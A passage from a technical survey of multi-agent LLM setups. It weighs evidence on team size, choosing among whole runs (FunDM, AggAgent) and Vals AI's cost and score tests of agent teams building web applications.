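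The statistical evidence for the 45% threshold is also weaker than it first appears. One term in the regression measures whether adding agents helps less when the single agent is better. It is significant in an ordinary analysis (p = 0.004), but not after accounting for the similarity of results from the same benchmark (p = 0.105). The general tendency is plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish 45% as a fixed boundary.

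The regression correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of configurations held out from the original data. It did less well on three newer models. It predicted that hybrid teams would be best at web research with these models, but centralised or decentralised teams did best with all three.

Limits on team size may also depend on how agents communicate. Kim and colleagues tested up to nine agents and found that the number of turns rose faster than the number of agents. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) attributes such results to agents reading too much of each other's output. Its system, ScaleMAS, limits how much each agent reads, and performance kept rising up to 128 agents. As the group grew, more of the correct answers combined evidence that different agents had found. Adding an agent that failed at every step did no noticeable harm, because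 it published nothing for the others to read. A hostile agent that published convincing falsehoods would be a harder test.

### Choosing among whole runs

A user can also run an agent several times and select one complete result, instead of joining the results or voting at each step. On software tasks, selecting can work much better than joining. In *FunDM*, choosing among runs with a judge model solved about 19 more issues out of 100 than choosing at random from the same runs. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, joining the work of three independent agents lowered the average score on software repair by almost eight points. This contrast overstates the benefit of selection, because the two tests used different issues and every issue in *FunDM* had both good and bad attempts.

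Selecting among whole runs is harder than selecting among short answers, because a run may contain hundreds of commands and file changes, and the judge has to find the important ones. Selection also can't combine parts of different runs. If one run finds the right cause of a bug and another writes the better repair, the judge has to choose between them.

*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Lee, Yen and colleagues, 2026) studies how to combine independent runs of web searches and long research tasks. Comparing only the final answers discards what the runs found earlier, but the complete records together are too long for a model's context window. The paper's system, AggAgent, gives the records to another agent, which explores them as an environment and writes the final response. Because the runs remain independent until they finish, a mistake in one can't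 spread to the others, though the last agent can still be misled by what it reads.

This arrangement may preserve useful evidence from a failed run, but an agent that searches in the wrong place for an hour gets no correction until the hour is over. Communication during the work has its clearest potential advantage in such cases, because a message from another agent could redirect the search early.

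### Teams that build web applications

Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested current models on larger software projects. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 web applications from written specifications, first as single agents and then as teams. In a team, a lead agent could delegate work to up to five subagents at once. Other agents then tested each finished application by clicking through it, and the score is the average share of tests passed.

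Each model worked at two levels of reasoning effort, medium and maximum:

| Model and effort | Single agent | Cost | Time | Team | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium | 77.6% | $1.22 | 12.4 min | 84.9% | $3.07 | 11.9 min |
| Sol, maximum | 89.0% | $4.82 | 38.4 min | 90.4% | $8.54 | 27.6 min |
| Opus, medium | 91.5% | $4.08 | 20.3 min | 91.2% | $9.10 | 26.6 min |
| Opus, maximum | 89.8% | $23.77 | 74.7 min | 93.2% | $122 | 174.1 min |

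Costs are averages per application and times are medians. Teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as single agents. The only statistically significant difference was Sol's gain of 7.3 points at medium effort (95% interval 2.3 to 12.4, p = 0.005). The other three differences ranged from −0.3 to +3.4 points. Their intervals are wide enough to allow a useful gain, especially for Opus at maximum effort, where the upper end is 8.3 points.

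Most of the additional cost came from reading, because each subagent has its own copy of the specification and its own working notes, and the software resends both with every call. At maximum effort, the Opus subagents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent.

The leads also divided the work differently. Sol usually assigned the parts within the first few minutes, let the subagents work in parallel and tested the result itself. Opus first wrote down how the parts should fit together, then sent out builders and testers in waves. This explains why Sol's teams finished sooner than its single agents, while Opus's teams took longer.

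Even Sol's significant gain might be due to the lead's instructions rather than the use of several agents. The lead was told to divide the work, combine the parts and verify the result, and a single agent explicitly told to verify its work might also have improved. A single Sol agent at maximum effort scored 4.1 points more than the medium-effort team, though it cost 57% more and took about three times as long.

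Vals AI compared teams with single runs, so the test doesn't show whether a team would beat several independent runs at the same cost. The medium-effort Sol team cost as much as 2.5 single runs. One Opus team at maximum effort cost as much as about 30 single Opus runs at medium effort, which score 91.5% on average. A selector would have to test the applications these runs produce without the official grader, and paying for that testing would leave less money for runs.
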